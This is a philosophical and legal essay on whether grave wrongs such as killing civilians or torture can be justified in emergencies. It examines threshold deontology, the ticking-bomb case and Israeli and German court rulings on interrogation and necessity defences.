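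Nathanson would forbid the attack. Like Coady and Bellamy, he wants a rule without exceptions, because he expects people to misjudge which dangers are grave enough. Primoratz thinks such slippery-slope arguments get weaker as keeping the rule does more harm. He imagines telling a people about to be exterminated that they must accept their fate, because saving themselves would encourage others to break the rule without good reason. That would be a dreadful thing to tell them, but his example leaves out the two million people in the large state, who could ask why they should die because of a danger they did nothing to create.

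In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, Waldron asks whether an enemy could use the exemption too. Suppose the small country has enough weapons to wipe out the large state's people and has begun to use them. The large state's leaders could then say that their people face extermination, and that only killing everyone in the small country will prevent it. Lund's version of the doctrine rules this out because it applies only to a country fighting a just war. In practice this may not help much, since most governments at war think their cause is just. The restriction also raises a problem of principle, because the ban on attacking civilians normally binds both sides, whatever they are fighting for. If a people's survival can override the ban, a defender of Lund's version needs to explain why the survival of the large state's people, including its children, cannot.

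The children are also a problem for any attempt to justify the small country's attack as self-defence. Benbaji takes the self-defence argument from the philosopher Daniel Statman, who noticed that killing two million people to save one million does not look like the lesser evil. Numbers matter less in self-defence, where a victim may kill ten culpable attackers to save his own life. But Statman points out that a street cleaner or a young child in the large state is not responsible for the attack, and he concludes that self-defence cannot justify the exemption.

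Benbaji tries to defend the idea of a lesser evil by arguing that murder is worse when the killers believe their victims have no moral worth and think they are doing good by killing them. The extermination of the small country could therefore be a greater evil than the deaths of two million people. This would explain why many people think of Nazism as a special case. But it makes the permission depend on what the attackers believe. If the large state wanted only the small country's oil and admitted that its inhabitants had rights, the small country would have a weaker case for defending itself, even though its people would still be killed.

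### Why 1,000 lives and not 999?

A threshold deontologist has to say how much harm is enough to override a prohibition. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives, and terrorists will kill 999 hostages unless an official kills one innocent stranger. The official must refuse. If he then learns that the terrorists are holding a thousandth hostage in another room, he may kill the stranger. The one extra life makes the killing permissible, even though he could not have killed the stranger to save that hostage alone.

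*Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) discusses the legal philosopher Michael Moore, a self-described threshold deontologist. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) sums up Alexander's objection that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary". On this view, they have no basis in the rest of the theory, and deontologists add them only to escape counterexamples.

*Deontology and the Arbitrary* develops the objection with a similar series of cases, which runs from killing one person to save one to killing one person to save 400. It sets out four claims that cannot all be true:

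1. There is some number at which the wrong act becomes right.
2. There is no non-arbitrary way to say what the number is.
3. That number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

A theory can draw a sharp line without being arbitrary. A simple consequentialist sees no gain in killing one person to save one, but would kill one to save two. He can explain this threshold because he is comparing lives with lives. *Deontology and the Arbitrary* makes a similar point about a driver who breaks the speed limit to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. People may disagree about how fast he may go, but they know what to compare, because the limit exists to protect life and he is trying to save one. For a deontologist, the wrongness of murder does not come from its consequences, so it is unclear how to weigh that wrongness against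 a number of lives.

Some deontologists say that a wise person can find the threshold by judgement. The paper replies that judgement must be based on some fact, and no fact about the hostages seems to favour setting the threshold at 1,000 rather than 999.

The most popular response is to deny that there is an exact number. Nobody becomes bald by losing one particular hair, yet some people are clearly bald. In the same way, killing one person to save ten might be clearly wrong and killing one to save a million clearly permissible, with no exact point where the change occurs. This removes the sudden change at 1,000. But it does not explain why the unclear cases begin in the hundreds and not the tens, and it leaves an official facing an unclear case without an answer.

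A sliding threshold rises with the wrongness of the act. It might allow the official to torture a stranger to save 300 people, but to kill him only if that would save 1,000. This explains why the numbers differ, but each still needs a justification.

Deontologists can also deny that they have added anything to their theory, because they already follow the stronger duty when two conflict. The duty to rescue people gets stronger as more of them are in danger, while the duty not to kill the stranger stays the same, so with enough hostages the duty to rescue will be stronger. This is the best of the replies because it explains why there should be a threshold. But it doesn't settle where the threshold is, and it assumes that the two duties can be compared on one scale, which is the point in dispute. The objection therefore weakens threshold deontology as a theory, but it matters less to an official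 whose case is far above or below any plausible threshold.

Walzer also has to count the end of a community as a loss in addition to its members' deaths, because no threshold for the number of lives saved could explain why the small country may kill two million people to save one million. The same difficulty then arises about the size of the community. If a nation of a million is large enough, a critic can ask whether an island of 10,000 people is too, or a village of 300 with its own language.

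### Threats without an enemy

A community can also die without anyone attacking it. Sandin imagines a poor region where families live so close to their pigs and ducks that new flu viruses often develop there. There is compelling evidence that an unusually contagious and deadly one is emerging. The farmers know nothing about it, and there is no time to teach them. Other communities face being almost wiped out unless someone isolates the farmers or forces them to take drugs that will kill some of them.

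Sandin thinks Walzer's doctrine could extend to this case, but he doubts it is defensible. Communities have often disappeared and ways of life have changed without any moral catastrophe. He also imagines that the only way to save one small community is to kill a much larger number of people scattered across many others, for example everyone above a certain age. No other community would die out, so the doctrine seems to permit the killing, a conclusion most people would surely find appalling.

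Orend's view also applies to the flu, because people struggle to survive whatever threatens them. But his rules would not always help them. If the authorities announced their plans, the farmers might run away and spread the virus faster.

If the exemption is a form of self-defence, it should not cover natural threats. In Benbaji's example, the United States may not redirect an asteroid from New York to Libya, even to save hundreds of thousands of people. Sandin's farmers are a harder case, because the danger comes from their own farms, though they are no more to blame for it than the Libyans are. The danger's origin might justify isolating the farmers, since many people accept quarantine for those who carry a dangerous disease through no fault of their own, but it is a much weaker reason for giving them drugs that may kill them.

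Sandin's case also assumes that the authorities know what will work. He notes that there is little evidence on quarantine during flu pandemics, and that quarantine probably does less than people think once a virus is spreading widely. Containing an outbreak at its source seems possible in theory, but a real health minister would have to decide whether to harm the farmers without knowing whether doing so would save anyone.

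## What does the ticking-bomb case prove?

The ticking-bomb case leaves out the uncertainty that Sandin's health minister would face. It assumes that torture will save the city and nothing else will, so the only question left is whether torture would still be wrong. Most people think it would not. Their answer is good evidence that they reject an absolute prohibition of torture, but it gives little reason to think any government should permit it.

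### What the case assumes

In 1978, the American philosopher Henry Shue wrote an early version of the ticking-bomb case, which appears in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Why Talk about Ticking Time-Bombs?* In it, a fanatic has hidden a nuclear device in the heart of Paris and would rather die than help anyone find it. There is no time to evacuate the people, or even the movable art treasures. In Michael Levin's version, written for Newsweek, an atomic bomb in Manhattan is set to go off at noon, and the police catch a terrorist at ten in the morning. Levin saw no grounds for sparing him "the most excruciating possible pain".

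Both versions take a good deal for granted. Two American philosophers have spelled out most of it, Allhoff in *A Defense of Torture* (2005) to defend the case and Luban in *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb* (2008) to attack it. Put together, the assumptions are these:

1. There is a bomb, and it will soon kill many people unless someone stops it.
2. The captive is the right person.
3. He knows where the bomb is, or how to defuse it.
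4. He will not talk without torture.
5. Under torture he will tell the truth in time. He will not hold out, mislead his interrogators, lose consciousness or die.
6. What he tells them will be enough to stop the bomb.
7. Nothing else, such as emptying the building, would save the victims.
8. Torturing him will do no further harm. It will not spread to other prisoners, damage the institutions that use it, or provoke more attacks.

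The case also assumes that the officials know all of this is true. It therefore passes all six tests for an emergency claim by assumption, without any argument. Passing the effectiveness test, which the bombing of German cities failed in 1940–41, requires four of the eight assumptions: the officials have the right captive, the captive has the information, he will reveal it truthfully in time, and it will be enough.

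The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld says the ticking-bomb argument has greatly influenced voters and policy-makers. Luban (2005), in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, cites Alan Dershowitz, the law professor who proposed that judges issue warrants for torture. After the attacks of September 2001, Dershowitz often asked his audiences for a show of hands on using nonlethal torture in a ticking-bomb case, and almost everyone supported it.

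People answer differently when the question includes no deadline and no guarantee that torture would work. Scheppele (2005), in *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”*, reports a January 2005 poll that asked such a question. In it, 59 per cent of Americans said they would not approve of their government torturing known terrorists, even if the terrorists knew details of future attacks and the government thought torture necessary. Dershowitz's audiences were not a random sample, so their answers are hard to compare with the poll.

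### What its defenders take it to show

Allhoff relies on a form of argument called separation of cases. If a patient has either measles or rubella, and both would keep him off work, his doctor can send him home without waiting for the blood test. Allhoff applies the same reasoning to moral theories. Philosophers disagree about which theory is correct, but if every plausible one permits torture in the ticking-bomb case, then torture is permissible there.

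Allhoff thinks almost all the moral theories he considers would permit torturing the captive. A utilitarian would do it, and if side effects threaten that result, Allhoff adjusts the case to remove them. A deontologist who wants to minimise violations of rights would violate the captive's rights to protect everyone else's. Robert Nozick objected to making one person bear burdens for the benefit of others, but he left open what to do about "catastrophic moral horror". The captive is also hardly a bystander, since he planted the bomb. A virtuous person would find it less vicious to torture once than to let many people die. Self-interested people choosing rules for their society would permit the torture, because they are far more likely to be a bomber's victims than to be bombers.

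Kantians are the exception. Allhoff rejects their theory because, he argues, a moral view that cannot accommodate our intuition about the ticking bomb is implausible.

Allhoff removes the one theory that forbids torture in this case, and he removes it for that reason. His argument therefore rests almost entirely on the intuition that torture is permissible here, and the long list of theories supports it less than it seems to. The argument gives little reason for a Kantian to change his mind if he has thought hard about the bomb and still believes that torture would be wrong.

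But Allhoff's method is standard in moral philosophy. Many deontologists reject consequentialism because it seems to require a surgeon to kill a healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. Surgeons do not face this choice, but few deontologists think that matters. Anyone who uses the surgeon case against consequentialism cannot dismiss the ticking-bomb case merely because it is unlikely.

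Allhoff's conclusion applies only to highly idealised cases, but it is enough to refute absolutism, since an absolute prohibition allows no exceptions. The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff also uses extreme examples against absolutism. *On the Ethics of Torture*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarises him as holding that for any act that seems always wrong, we can imagine a situation in which a reasonable person would have to allow it.

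If that is true, the ticking-bomb case shows very little about torture in particular. Suppose the captive won't talk however much he is tortured, but will talk at once if officials torture his six-year-old daughter. With a million lives at stake, many people who accept the original argument will feel some pressure to accept this one too. Few of them would conclude that a government should have a policy on torturing children. Most would say that the example is horrible, that it may show no rule is absolute, and that the rule against torturing children should stay exactly as it is.

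Allhoff's conditions are jointly *sufficient*, meaning that torture is permissible if all of them hold. He does not claim that they are *necessary*, so a critic cannot show that torture is always wrong in practice by pointing out that the conditions never all hold. Nor can a defender of torture use the ticking-bomb case to draw a conclusion about a suspect who may or may not know something, because the case doesn't establish whether torture is permissible when a condition fails. Allhoff accepts that the case does not by itself justify the "stress and duress" methods then in use at Guantánamo Bay, though he thinks that ruling out Kant's theory makes it easier to justify some torture in the real world.

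### Who would do the torturing?

Shue accepted in 1978 that torture might be permissible in a case like the Paris bomb, but he denied that this mattered much. He suggested that "artificial cases make bad ethics", just as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law. Common Dreams (2009) quotes his conclusion that the gap between invented and real cases is a further reason to keep torture prohibited and make it an international crime.

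Shue returned to the question almost thirty years later in *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), which argues that competent torture needs a standing institution. Levin's police have two hours to break a man who would rather die than talk. Somebody has to know how to hurt him badly without killing him or knocking him out, and how to tell a true answer from a plausible lie. An official who has never done this before will probably fail. A government that wants skilled torturers ready for an emergency that comes once in thirty years must recruit and train them beforehand, and keep them in practice until it comes.

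This is the most damaging reply to anyone who wants to base a policy on the case, because it shows that two of the case's assumptions are in tension. The better the torture works, the more likely it is that a permanent organisation supports it, and the harder it is to believe that torturing this captive will have no wider effects.

A defender could say that armies train for many things they hope never to do, and that interrogators could practise on volunteers. American instructors already subject soldiers to mild forms of torture to prepare them for capture. But a volunteer knows that the instructor will stop and is not trying to destroy a city, so practising on him teaches an interrogator little about whether a fanatic is telling the truth. Even a school that used only volunteers would be an institution, with a budget and staff who believe in the value of their work.

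Scheppele, an American scholar of law and sociology, also points out that people telling the story usually ask what *you* would do, as if you and the terrorist were alone. In practice, the person in the room would be a professional interrogator following rules that somebody else wrote. She concludes that the real question is whether a nation should have a policy of torture, and that this is a very different moral question from what one desperate person should do.

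### From an exception to a practice

Luban's 2005 article makes the same distinction. The ticking-bomb case is about a single decision by officials who would never normally torture anyone, whereas governments decide how to interrogate people through policies, guidelines and training. A guideline that lets interrogators torture anyone who probably knows of a planned attack might apply to several hundred prisoners in a year. The ticking-bomb argument covers only the one prisoner who certainly knows, and it does not establish how many of the others a government may torture by mistake.

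In the later article, Luban also objects to treating the choice as a puzzle. He thinks "the unthinkable" is an important moral category. A couple short of money do not weigh selling their baby against taking out a loan, and if they did, something would already have gone wrong, even if they decided against the sale. Luban thinks torture used to be unthinkable in this way. He argues that the ticking-bomb case presents a cartoonish situation as real, turns a moral choice into a "stylized brain-teaser", and so gets people used to considering torture.

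Luban suspects that anger contributes to the story's appeal. People may hate the captive and want him to suffer, and then mistake this for a wish to save lives. We could test this by changing the captive. Suppose that only a hostage knows where the bomb is. She saw the terrorists hide it, and she is too frightened of them to speak. Torturing her would save just as many people, but most of us would be much more reluctant to do it. We would expect this reluctance if Luban is right, but there is also a less discreditable explanation, which is that the terrorist is to blame for the danger and the hostage is not.

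The argument that torture should remain unthinkable is hard to assess. A society may well be safer when its officials never consider torture. But philosophers cannot make torture unthinkable again by refusing to discuss the ticking-bomb case once politicians and newspapers are discussing it. Luban's own criticism of the case shows how useful it can be to think about such cases in detail.

### From "whether" to "how much"

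Scheppele believes that torture is always wrong, but she sets that belief aside to examine how the ticking-bomb story changes a debate. Someone who says that torture is never acceptable is presented with the nuclear bomb and admits that he would torture the captive. He has given up "never", and the debate moves on to how serious the consequences have to be. If a million lives are enough, then perhaps so are a thousand, or a hundred. In a war on terrorism, the next attack can always be large enough to justify torture on these terms.

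Scheppele cites General Albano Harguindeguy, one of the chief perpetrators of Argentina's "dirty war", who asked people to imagine a bomb that would go off in an apartment building within ten or twenty minutes and kill two hundred residents. He used the story to justify torturing opponents of the regime. Scheppele writes that nearly everyone who tells a version of it ends by justifying torture in at least some cases. The only exception she knows of is the legal scholar Charles Black, who in 1961 imagined an atom bomb in a city and the one man who could find it sitting "grinning and silent" in a police station twenty miles away.

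None of this shows that the first step is a mistake. Threshold deontologists can consistently allow torture to save a million people and forbid it to save a hundred, but without an agreed threshold they will find it hard to resist proposals to lower it. Scheppele's argument is therefore best read as a warning about public debate. It is a good warning because someone who admits he would torture in the Manhattan case has agreed only to that case with all its assumptions, and the next case he is asked about will usually lack several of them.

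### Can all the assumptions be true together?

The British philosopher Bob Brecher goes further in *Torture and the Ticking Bomb* (2007), arguing that the case is incoherent because its assumptions cannot all be true at once.

The most obvious conflict concerns time. If the bomb will go off in ten minutes, a fanatic has to hold out for only that long, or give one false address that takes that long to check. If it will go off in three days, torture has longer to work, but so do search teams, informers and evacuation. Knowledge raises a similar problem. Police who are certain that this man planted this bomb must have learned a lot about the plot, and that information may well lead them to the bomb without him.

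These reasons suggest that such a case would be very rare, but they do not show that it is impossible. A bomb could leave just enough time for torture and too little for anything else, as Levin's two hours might. So Brecher's objection does not save absolutism, but it does bear on how likely a real case is to resemble the imaginary one.

That probability is easy to overestimate. Suppose officials are sure that there is a bomb, and that torture will be justified only if five more things are true: they have the right man, he knows where the bomb is, he will tell the truth in time if they torture him, his answer will be enough to stop the explosion, and nothing milder would work. If each of these is 80 per cent likely and they are independent of one another, the probability that all five are true is

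0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about 33 per cent. An official who is fairly confident about every step will be wrong about the whole two times in three. If each condition is only 50 per cent likely, the probability falls to about 3 per cent.

The figures are illustrative, and the conditions would not really be independent. Evidence that the police have the right man also makes it more likely that he knows where the bomb is, which raises the overall probability. A deadline short enough to rule out a search lowers it, because the captive can hold out more easily. If five conditions each have a probability of 80 per cent, the probability that all are true could be anything from zero to 80 per cent, depending on how they are connected.

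If the bomb would kill a million people, even the lower probability is easily enough for someone who cares only about the number of lives. A 33 per cent chance of success saves about 330,000 lives on average, and a 3 per cent chance about 31,000. Even one chance in 100,000 saves an average of ten lives, which on that view more than outweighs the torture of one man. If the bomb would kill twenty people, the averages at 33 and 3 per cent are about 6.6 and 0.6 lives.

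Doubt alone therefore does not defeat the argument. With a million lives at stake, doubt makes the argument more alarming, because it then permits torture on almost no evidence. Officials who acted on the 3 per cent chance would torture about 32 people for every one whose torture saved a city. The other 31 might include men mistaken for someone else, men who knew nothing, and men who lied. Few people who support torture in the ticking-bomb case have agreed to torture on those odds.

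A threshold deontologist can refuse to use averages here. He can say that such a serious prohibition gives way only when officials have very strong reasons to believe that torture will work, as Primoratz says about attacks on civilians. Even a consequentialist must also count the harm that torture might cause. A false answer might send the bomb squad to the wrong district, and news of the torture might help the terrorists to recruit. A consequentialist who counts a one in 100,000 chance of saving the city must also count a similar chance of provoking the next bomb.

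### Are imaginary cases a fair test?

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks critics have been too quick to blame the ticking-bomb example. In *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, he compares it to an experiment. A philosopher who wants to know whether intentions affect what we may do can invent two cases that differ only in the agent's intention and see whether people judge them differently. Real cases differ in many ways at once. He also considers the ticking bomb more realistic than most examples philosophers use.

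McMahan is answering Albie Sachs, a South African who was tortured under apartheid and who finds it "horrific" to discuss torture through imaginary situations. Sachs describes collapsing on the floor while his interrogators poured water on him and prised his eyes open. McMahan agrees the passage is powerful but thinks its power comes from Sachs's innocence and the injustice of the regime. He asks readers to imagine the same words coming from an apartheid jailer who has been beaten and kept awake to make him reveal where he keeps the keys to the cells where prisoners are being tortured. McMahan reacts quite differently to that story.

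Allhoff, in the Oxford Uehiro Centre piece, sensibly suggests that critics stop objecting to the imaginary case and instead challenge its defenders to show that it is relevant. They could do this by finding a real situation in which the assumptions hold, or by explaining how a judgement about the perfect case supports a judgement about an imperfect one. Scheppele could accept this, since her complaint is that nobody has met the challenge.

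McMahan's main criticism of the case is that it tempts people to give the wrong reason for their answer. He imagines a captive who has planted no bomb but has ordered his men to torture one innocent person in an unknown place. The officials can stop them only by torturing the captive, and they will have to hurt him *more* than his men will hurt the victim. McMahan thinks this could still be permissible. If so, he argues, the reason is that the captive is responsible for someone having to suffer, and justice requires that it be him. It cannot be that torture is the lesser evil, since the captive suffers more than the victim would have. McMahan calls this justification *liability*, meaning that the captive has lost his right not to be harmed in this way because of his own wrongdoing.

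On this view, the million potential victims are mostly a distraction. McMahan can explain why it would be worse to torture the frightened hostage or the six-year-old daughter than the terrorist, which a simple count of lives cannot do. But his view does not limit permissible torture to catastrophes. A kidnapper who will not say where he has hidden a child could also be liable to torture, and police deal with kidnappers much more often than with nuclear bombs. And if the officials have the wrong man, the justification fails completely, because an innocent man is not liable to torture.

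McMahan replies that all defensive force carries this risk. A police officer who shoots a gunman may be wrong about who he is or what he intends, and we do not conclude that officers may never shoot. McMahan admits that the risk is generally much greater with torture, but calls this a difference of degree. It is, but the degree matters a great deal. The officer can usually see the gun, while the interrogator is trying to find out what is in someone's mind.

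McMahan also thinks it is hard to defend an absolute prohibition of torture while accepting that killing is sometimes right. Suppose a government agent is torturing a prisoner on a small island. The prisoner's friends are on the shore, an hour away by boat. They have rifles and a device that causes crippling pain at a distance without injuring the body. They could shoot the agent, which most people would allow if there were no other way to stop him. McMahan argues that they should use the device instead, because an hour of agony is less bad for the agent than death.

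This is persuasive about the island, but an interrogation differs in two ways that matter to opponents of torture. Shue stressed in his 1978 essay that the victim of torture is completely at the torturer's mercy, and that even in combat one must not attack the defenceless. The agent on the island is not defenceless, since he can still hurt his prisoner. Scheppele also cites the philosopher David Sussman, who argues that torture forces its victims to collude against themselves, by using their own feelings to make them betray what they care about. The device only stops the agent from acting. McMahan is probably right to doubt that this distinction could support an absolute ban on interrogational torture but not on the device, but it could explain why interrogators need a much stronger justification than rescuers do.

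### A moral exception without a legal one

McMahan accepts that torture can be permissible, and in very rare cases even required. He also thinks the law should prohibit it absolutely, except on people who freely consent, such as soldiers in training. He sees no contradiction, because laws have to work even when the wrong people apply them. Governments have tortured throughout history, almost always for unjust ends and usually against innocent people. Real cases in which torturing a known wrongdoer prevented a grave wrong for which he would have been responsible are hard to find. Cruel officials would find a legal exception useful far more often than decent ones, who might need it once in a lifetime.

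An official who really faced a ticking bomb would therefore have to break the law. McMahan has no firm view on how the official should be treated at trial, but he is inclined to deny him a necessity defence, because its existence would encourage others to break the law in the hope of using it. The official should expect at most an excuse or a lighter sentence. This is close to what Walzer wanted in 1973 for his politician with dirty hands, except that McMahan's official may have done nothing morally wrong.

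It is unfair to punish a person for doing what morality required, and McMahan accepts that this counts against such a law. But the alternative is unfair to the people whom officials would torture by mistake, and there would probably be far more of them.

His position also depends on facts that no thought experiment can establish. If a government could build an institution that tortured only guilty people, only when nothing else would work, and never on a hunch, his argument for an absolute legal ban would be much weaker. The ticking-bomb case gives no reason to believe such an institution is possible. People who want to legalise torture have to show how often interrogators would pick the right captive, how often the captive would give them true information they could not have got another way, and what the organisation would do in the years when there was no bomb.

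## Should the law allow an exception?

International law already has the rule McMahan favors. Article 2(2) of the 1984 UN *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* says that "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" can justify torture, including war, the threat of war, political instability or any other public emergency. The UN Committee against Torture, which monitors the treaty, reads this as an absolute ban that no state may suspend.

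The Convention's wording still leaves governments two ways to argue for an exception. They can say that what their officials did was not torture, which the Convention defines as severe pain or suffering that officials inflict on purpose, for example to get information. A separate article requires states to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture, but it does not repeat the words about exceptional circumstances. Since Article 2(2) rules out a *justification* for torture but does not mention excuses, governments can also say that their officials did wrong but do not deserve punishment.

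Suppose that torture, or some other grave wrong, really is the right thing to do once in a while. Lawmakers could respond in four ways:

1. An absolute ban. The official is guilty, and the courts punish him like anyone else.
2. A ban with leniency afterwards. He is guilty, but a prosecutor, a judge or a pardon softens the consequences.
3. A necessity defence. He is not guilty if the act was the only way to prevent a greater harm.
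4. Authorisation in advance. Someone with legal power gives permission beforehand, so he commits no offence.

Courts in Israel and Germany have had to choose between these designs in real cases.

### Permission beforehand

In 1987 an Israeli commission of inquiry led by Moshe Landau, a retired president of the Supreme Court, reported on how the security service, the Shin Bet, interrogated suspects. *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel*, a 1999 judgment of Israel's Supreme Court, summarises the commission's conclusions. An interrogator who needed information to save lives could apply "a moderate degree of physical pressure" if it was proportionate to the danger and did not amount to torture, and he could plead necessity if prosecuted. A secret second part of the report contained the detailed rules. The government accepted the recommendations, and a ministerial committee approved regulations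 under which senior officers authorised particular methods.

The commission rightly wanted to avoid both a security service that worked outside the law and politicians who praised the rule of law while ignoring what happened in the interrogation rooms. But it relied on a defence meant for a person on trial, and the government used that defence to support a set of operating rules.

Seven petitions eventually brought the arrangement before nine justices. The government argued that Israeli criminal law does not hold people liable for an act that is immediately necessary to save a life when there is no alternative, and it used the ticking bomb as its example. It reasoned that if such an act is not a crime and saves lives, society should want interrogators to do it, and their superiors may tell them when the conditions are met.

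All nine justices agreed that the methods were unlawful. Aharon Barak, the Court's president, wrote that the necessity defence is for "an improvised reaction to an unpredictable event". An agency that regularly interrogates terrorism suspects can predict the situation, so there is time to make rules. In Israel, only a statute may authorise officials to infringe human rights, and a defence against conviction does not give them that authority. A court might acquit a man who broke into a pharmacy to get insulin for a dying stranger, but that would not allow the ambulance service to instruct its crews to break into pharmacies.

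The Court barred violent shaking, crouching on tiptoe, sleep deprivation used to break a suspect, and the "Shabach" position, in which interrogators shackled a suspect to a low, tilted chair with a sack over his head and loud music playing. But it left the Knesset, Israel's parliament, free to pass a law authorising physical force, within constitutional limits. An interrogator who used force without authority could still plead necessity, and the attorney general could draw up guidelines on when not to prosecute. Justice Yaakov Kedmi wanted to suspend the judgment for a year so that the attorney general could approve exceptional methods in ticking-bomb cases while the Knesset considered the matter. None of the other justices joined him. Chachko (2017), in *‘Pressure Techniques’ and Oversight of Shin Bet Interrogations*, notes that the Knesset had still not passed a law authorising force eighteen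 years later.

Alan Dershowitz's proposal for torture warrants would create a law of this kind. In *Why Terrorism Works* (2002), he predicts that officials who face a ticking bomb will torture the captive whatever the law says. He would rather they asked a judge for a warrant first, because a signed warrant leaves a record and makes someone accountable. He also expects that officials would torture less if they had to apply for permission. He is surely right that secret torture is the hardest kind to control.

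A judge asked for a torture warrant could not check the facts that matter. In Levin's Manhattan case, the police have two hours. The judge would hear only from officials who are guessing what the captive knows, and would be afraid of refusing and letting the bomb go off. Dershowitz can reply that judges already issue search warrants quickly and on one-sided evidence, but a court can return papers seized in a mistaken search, whereas it cannot undo torture. Warrants also might not replace secret torture, because an official whose evidence was too weak for a warrant would have the same reasons as before to go ahead without one.

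Germany's parliament authorised a different act in advance. The Aviation Security Act of 2005 let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers were about to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop them. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the power down in February 2006 for two reasons. It held that the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in this way, and that killing innocent passengers and crew to save others would treat them as mere objects, violating their human dignity.

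Supporters of the law had argued that the passengers would be dead within minutes anyway. The Court answered that the constitution protects a life however little of it is left. It also doubted that a minister would know enough to decide, because the decision would have to be made very quickly, with poor information about who controlled the cockpit and what they intended, and the crew might be about to overpower the hijackers.

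The judges saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board, since they are responsible for the danger and can end it by turning back. This reasoning is close to McMahan's idea of liability. The Court did not decide how a criminal court should treat a minister or pilot who shot down a full airliner despite the ruling. It also left open what the state may ask of its citizens when an attack threatens to destroy the constitutional order, so even this very strict judgment does not settle Walzer's case. The International Court of Justice had similarly declined in 1996 to rule on nuclear weapons when a state's survival is at stake.

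Despite the ruling, the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said in 2007 that he would give the order if there were no other way to protect the public. He could not have lawful authority, so he was relying on an unwritten emergency power or on the mercy of a court.

### How a defence became a procedure

The Israeli attorney general, Elyakim Rubinstein, published his guidelines seven weeks after the 1999 judgment, and the Supreme Court of Israel's *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018) quotes them at length. He would consider not prosecuting an interrogator who had urgently needed information to prevent a concrete danger of severe harm, had no reasonable alternative, and had acted reasonably. He would decide each case separately, considering among other things which superiors had approved the act. The guidelines excluded routine intelligence-gathering and, according to Lawfare's *Back to the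 ‘Ticking Bomb’ Doctrine*, torture as the Convention defines it. The Shin Bet then wrote its own classified rules on how interrogators should consult their superiors.

The first big test was the Supreme Court of Israel's *Abu Ghosh v. Attorney General* (December 2017). In Chachko's account, Israel detained As'ad Abu Ghosh in 2007 because it suspected he made explosives for Hamas in Nablus. When ordinary questioning failed, his interrogators consulted their superiors and used what the Court called "pressure techniques" to find an explosives laboratory. They used them again because they believed there was another. He told them about both laboratories and named a man to whom he had given an explosive vest. A little over two weeks later, this information helped the Shin Bet find the vest hidden in the middle of Tel Aviv.

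Abu Ghosh said the interrogators had slammed him against walls, forced him into painful positions, kept him awake and threatened his family. The government denied some of this and said the rest was not torture. The Court refused to order a criminal investigation. It gave little weight to a medical report because doctors had written it more than five years after the interrogation, and it noted that his account had grown over time.

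This is about as good a case for an exception as any court has considered. The critic writing in Lawfare accepts that the discoveries probably saved many lives. But he doubts that an attack was imminent or that the interrogators had run out of time for lawful questioning, since sixteen days passed before the man Abu Ghosh had named gave the information that eventually led to the vest. The Court added that the interrogators could have used the same methods even if they had not been convinced that Abu Ghosh knew about this particular vest. Chachko seems right that this "looks more like an authorization than an excuse".

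*Tbeish* went further. Firas Tbeish had spent ten months in administrative detention (detention without trial) when new intelligence suggested that he knew where a Hamas cell kept more than ten weapons and that the cell planned to use them. He denied it for about a week. His interrogators then used "special means" on two days in September 2012, and he told them enough to find a large number of weapons. His statements also helped them get another man to admit planning a kidnapping. Tbeish alleged severe violence. The interrogators denied most of it, and the judges, who had seen classified evidence that his lawyers had not, accepted the official finding that nobody had tortured him.

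Nobody knew when the cell meant to attack. Justice Amit conceded that this was not a classic ticking bomb, but the Court held that the necessity defence applied. It relied on the 1999 judgment, in which Barak was willing to assume that "immediately necessary" required the *act* to be immediate but not the danger. On that reading, a bomb certain to explode could qualify even if it was not due to go off for a few weeks.

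That reading makes sense for Barak's bomb. If only the captive knows where it is, waiting until just before it explodes helps nobody. But we normally use imminence to judge whether slower remedies still have time to work. If the act has to be immediate but the danger does not, officials can meet the requirement whenever they believe a prisoner is their only source. The same reasoning could cover almost any member of an armed group who knows where the guns are, even when no attack has a date or a particular target.

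Tbeish's lawyers also argued that the consultation rules amounted to advance authorisation. Justice Elron replied that general instructions differ from advice about one prisoner in one interrogation. Amit pointed out that senior officers see intelligence that the interrogator does not, and that they can refuse or impose limits. These are good reasons to consult, since a prisoner would be no safer if the interrogator had to decide alone with only part of the intelligence. But the more carefully an agency reviews each request, the more its review process resembles a permanent system for deciding whom to hurt, and in 1999 the Court had said that only the legislature could create such a system.

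Elron added, though his decision did not depend on it, that some theories treat necessity as a justification rather than an excuse. On that view, the Shin Bet could reasonably train its interrogators for such acts.

The critic in Lawfare concludes that the ban on advance authorisation has become "almost meaningless", because the attorney general has announced when he will not prosecute and no Shin Bet interrogator has ever faced prosecution. Nils Melzer, the UN's special rapporteur on torture, said in a United Nations (2018) statement that the *Abu Ghosh* ruling amounted to a "license to torture". The government answers that interrogators rely on the defence in only a tiny percentage of cases. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check this. The rules are secret, there are no recordings of the interrogations, and hundreds of complaints had led to no criminal proceedings.

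### Guilty, with a small penalty

*Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, describes Germany's best-known case. On 27 September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, lured an eleven-year-old boy to his flat in Frankfurt, suffocated him, and then demanded a million euros from his parents. The police watched Gäfgen collect the ransom and arrested him on 30 September. He told them that other people were holding the boy. Early the next morning Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, ordered a detective to threaten Gäfgen with considerable pain and, if that failed, to have it inflicted. About ten minutes after the threat, Gäfgen revealed where he had left the body.

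The case matched much of the ticking-bomb story, since the police had the right man, he had the information, and he told the truth quickly. But the boy had already been dead for days. It is also doubtful that the threat was the only option. Daschner's heads of department had repeatedly opposed the order, proposing instead to keep questioning Gäfgen and to bring him face to face with the boy's family.

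Daschner had first ordered the use of force the evening before. A specially trained officer was to come by helicopter and cause pain without leaving marks, and a police doctor had agreed to supervise. Shue argued that competent torture needs an institution, and Daschner, a deputy police chief, had begun to assemble one in Frankfurt overnight.

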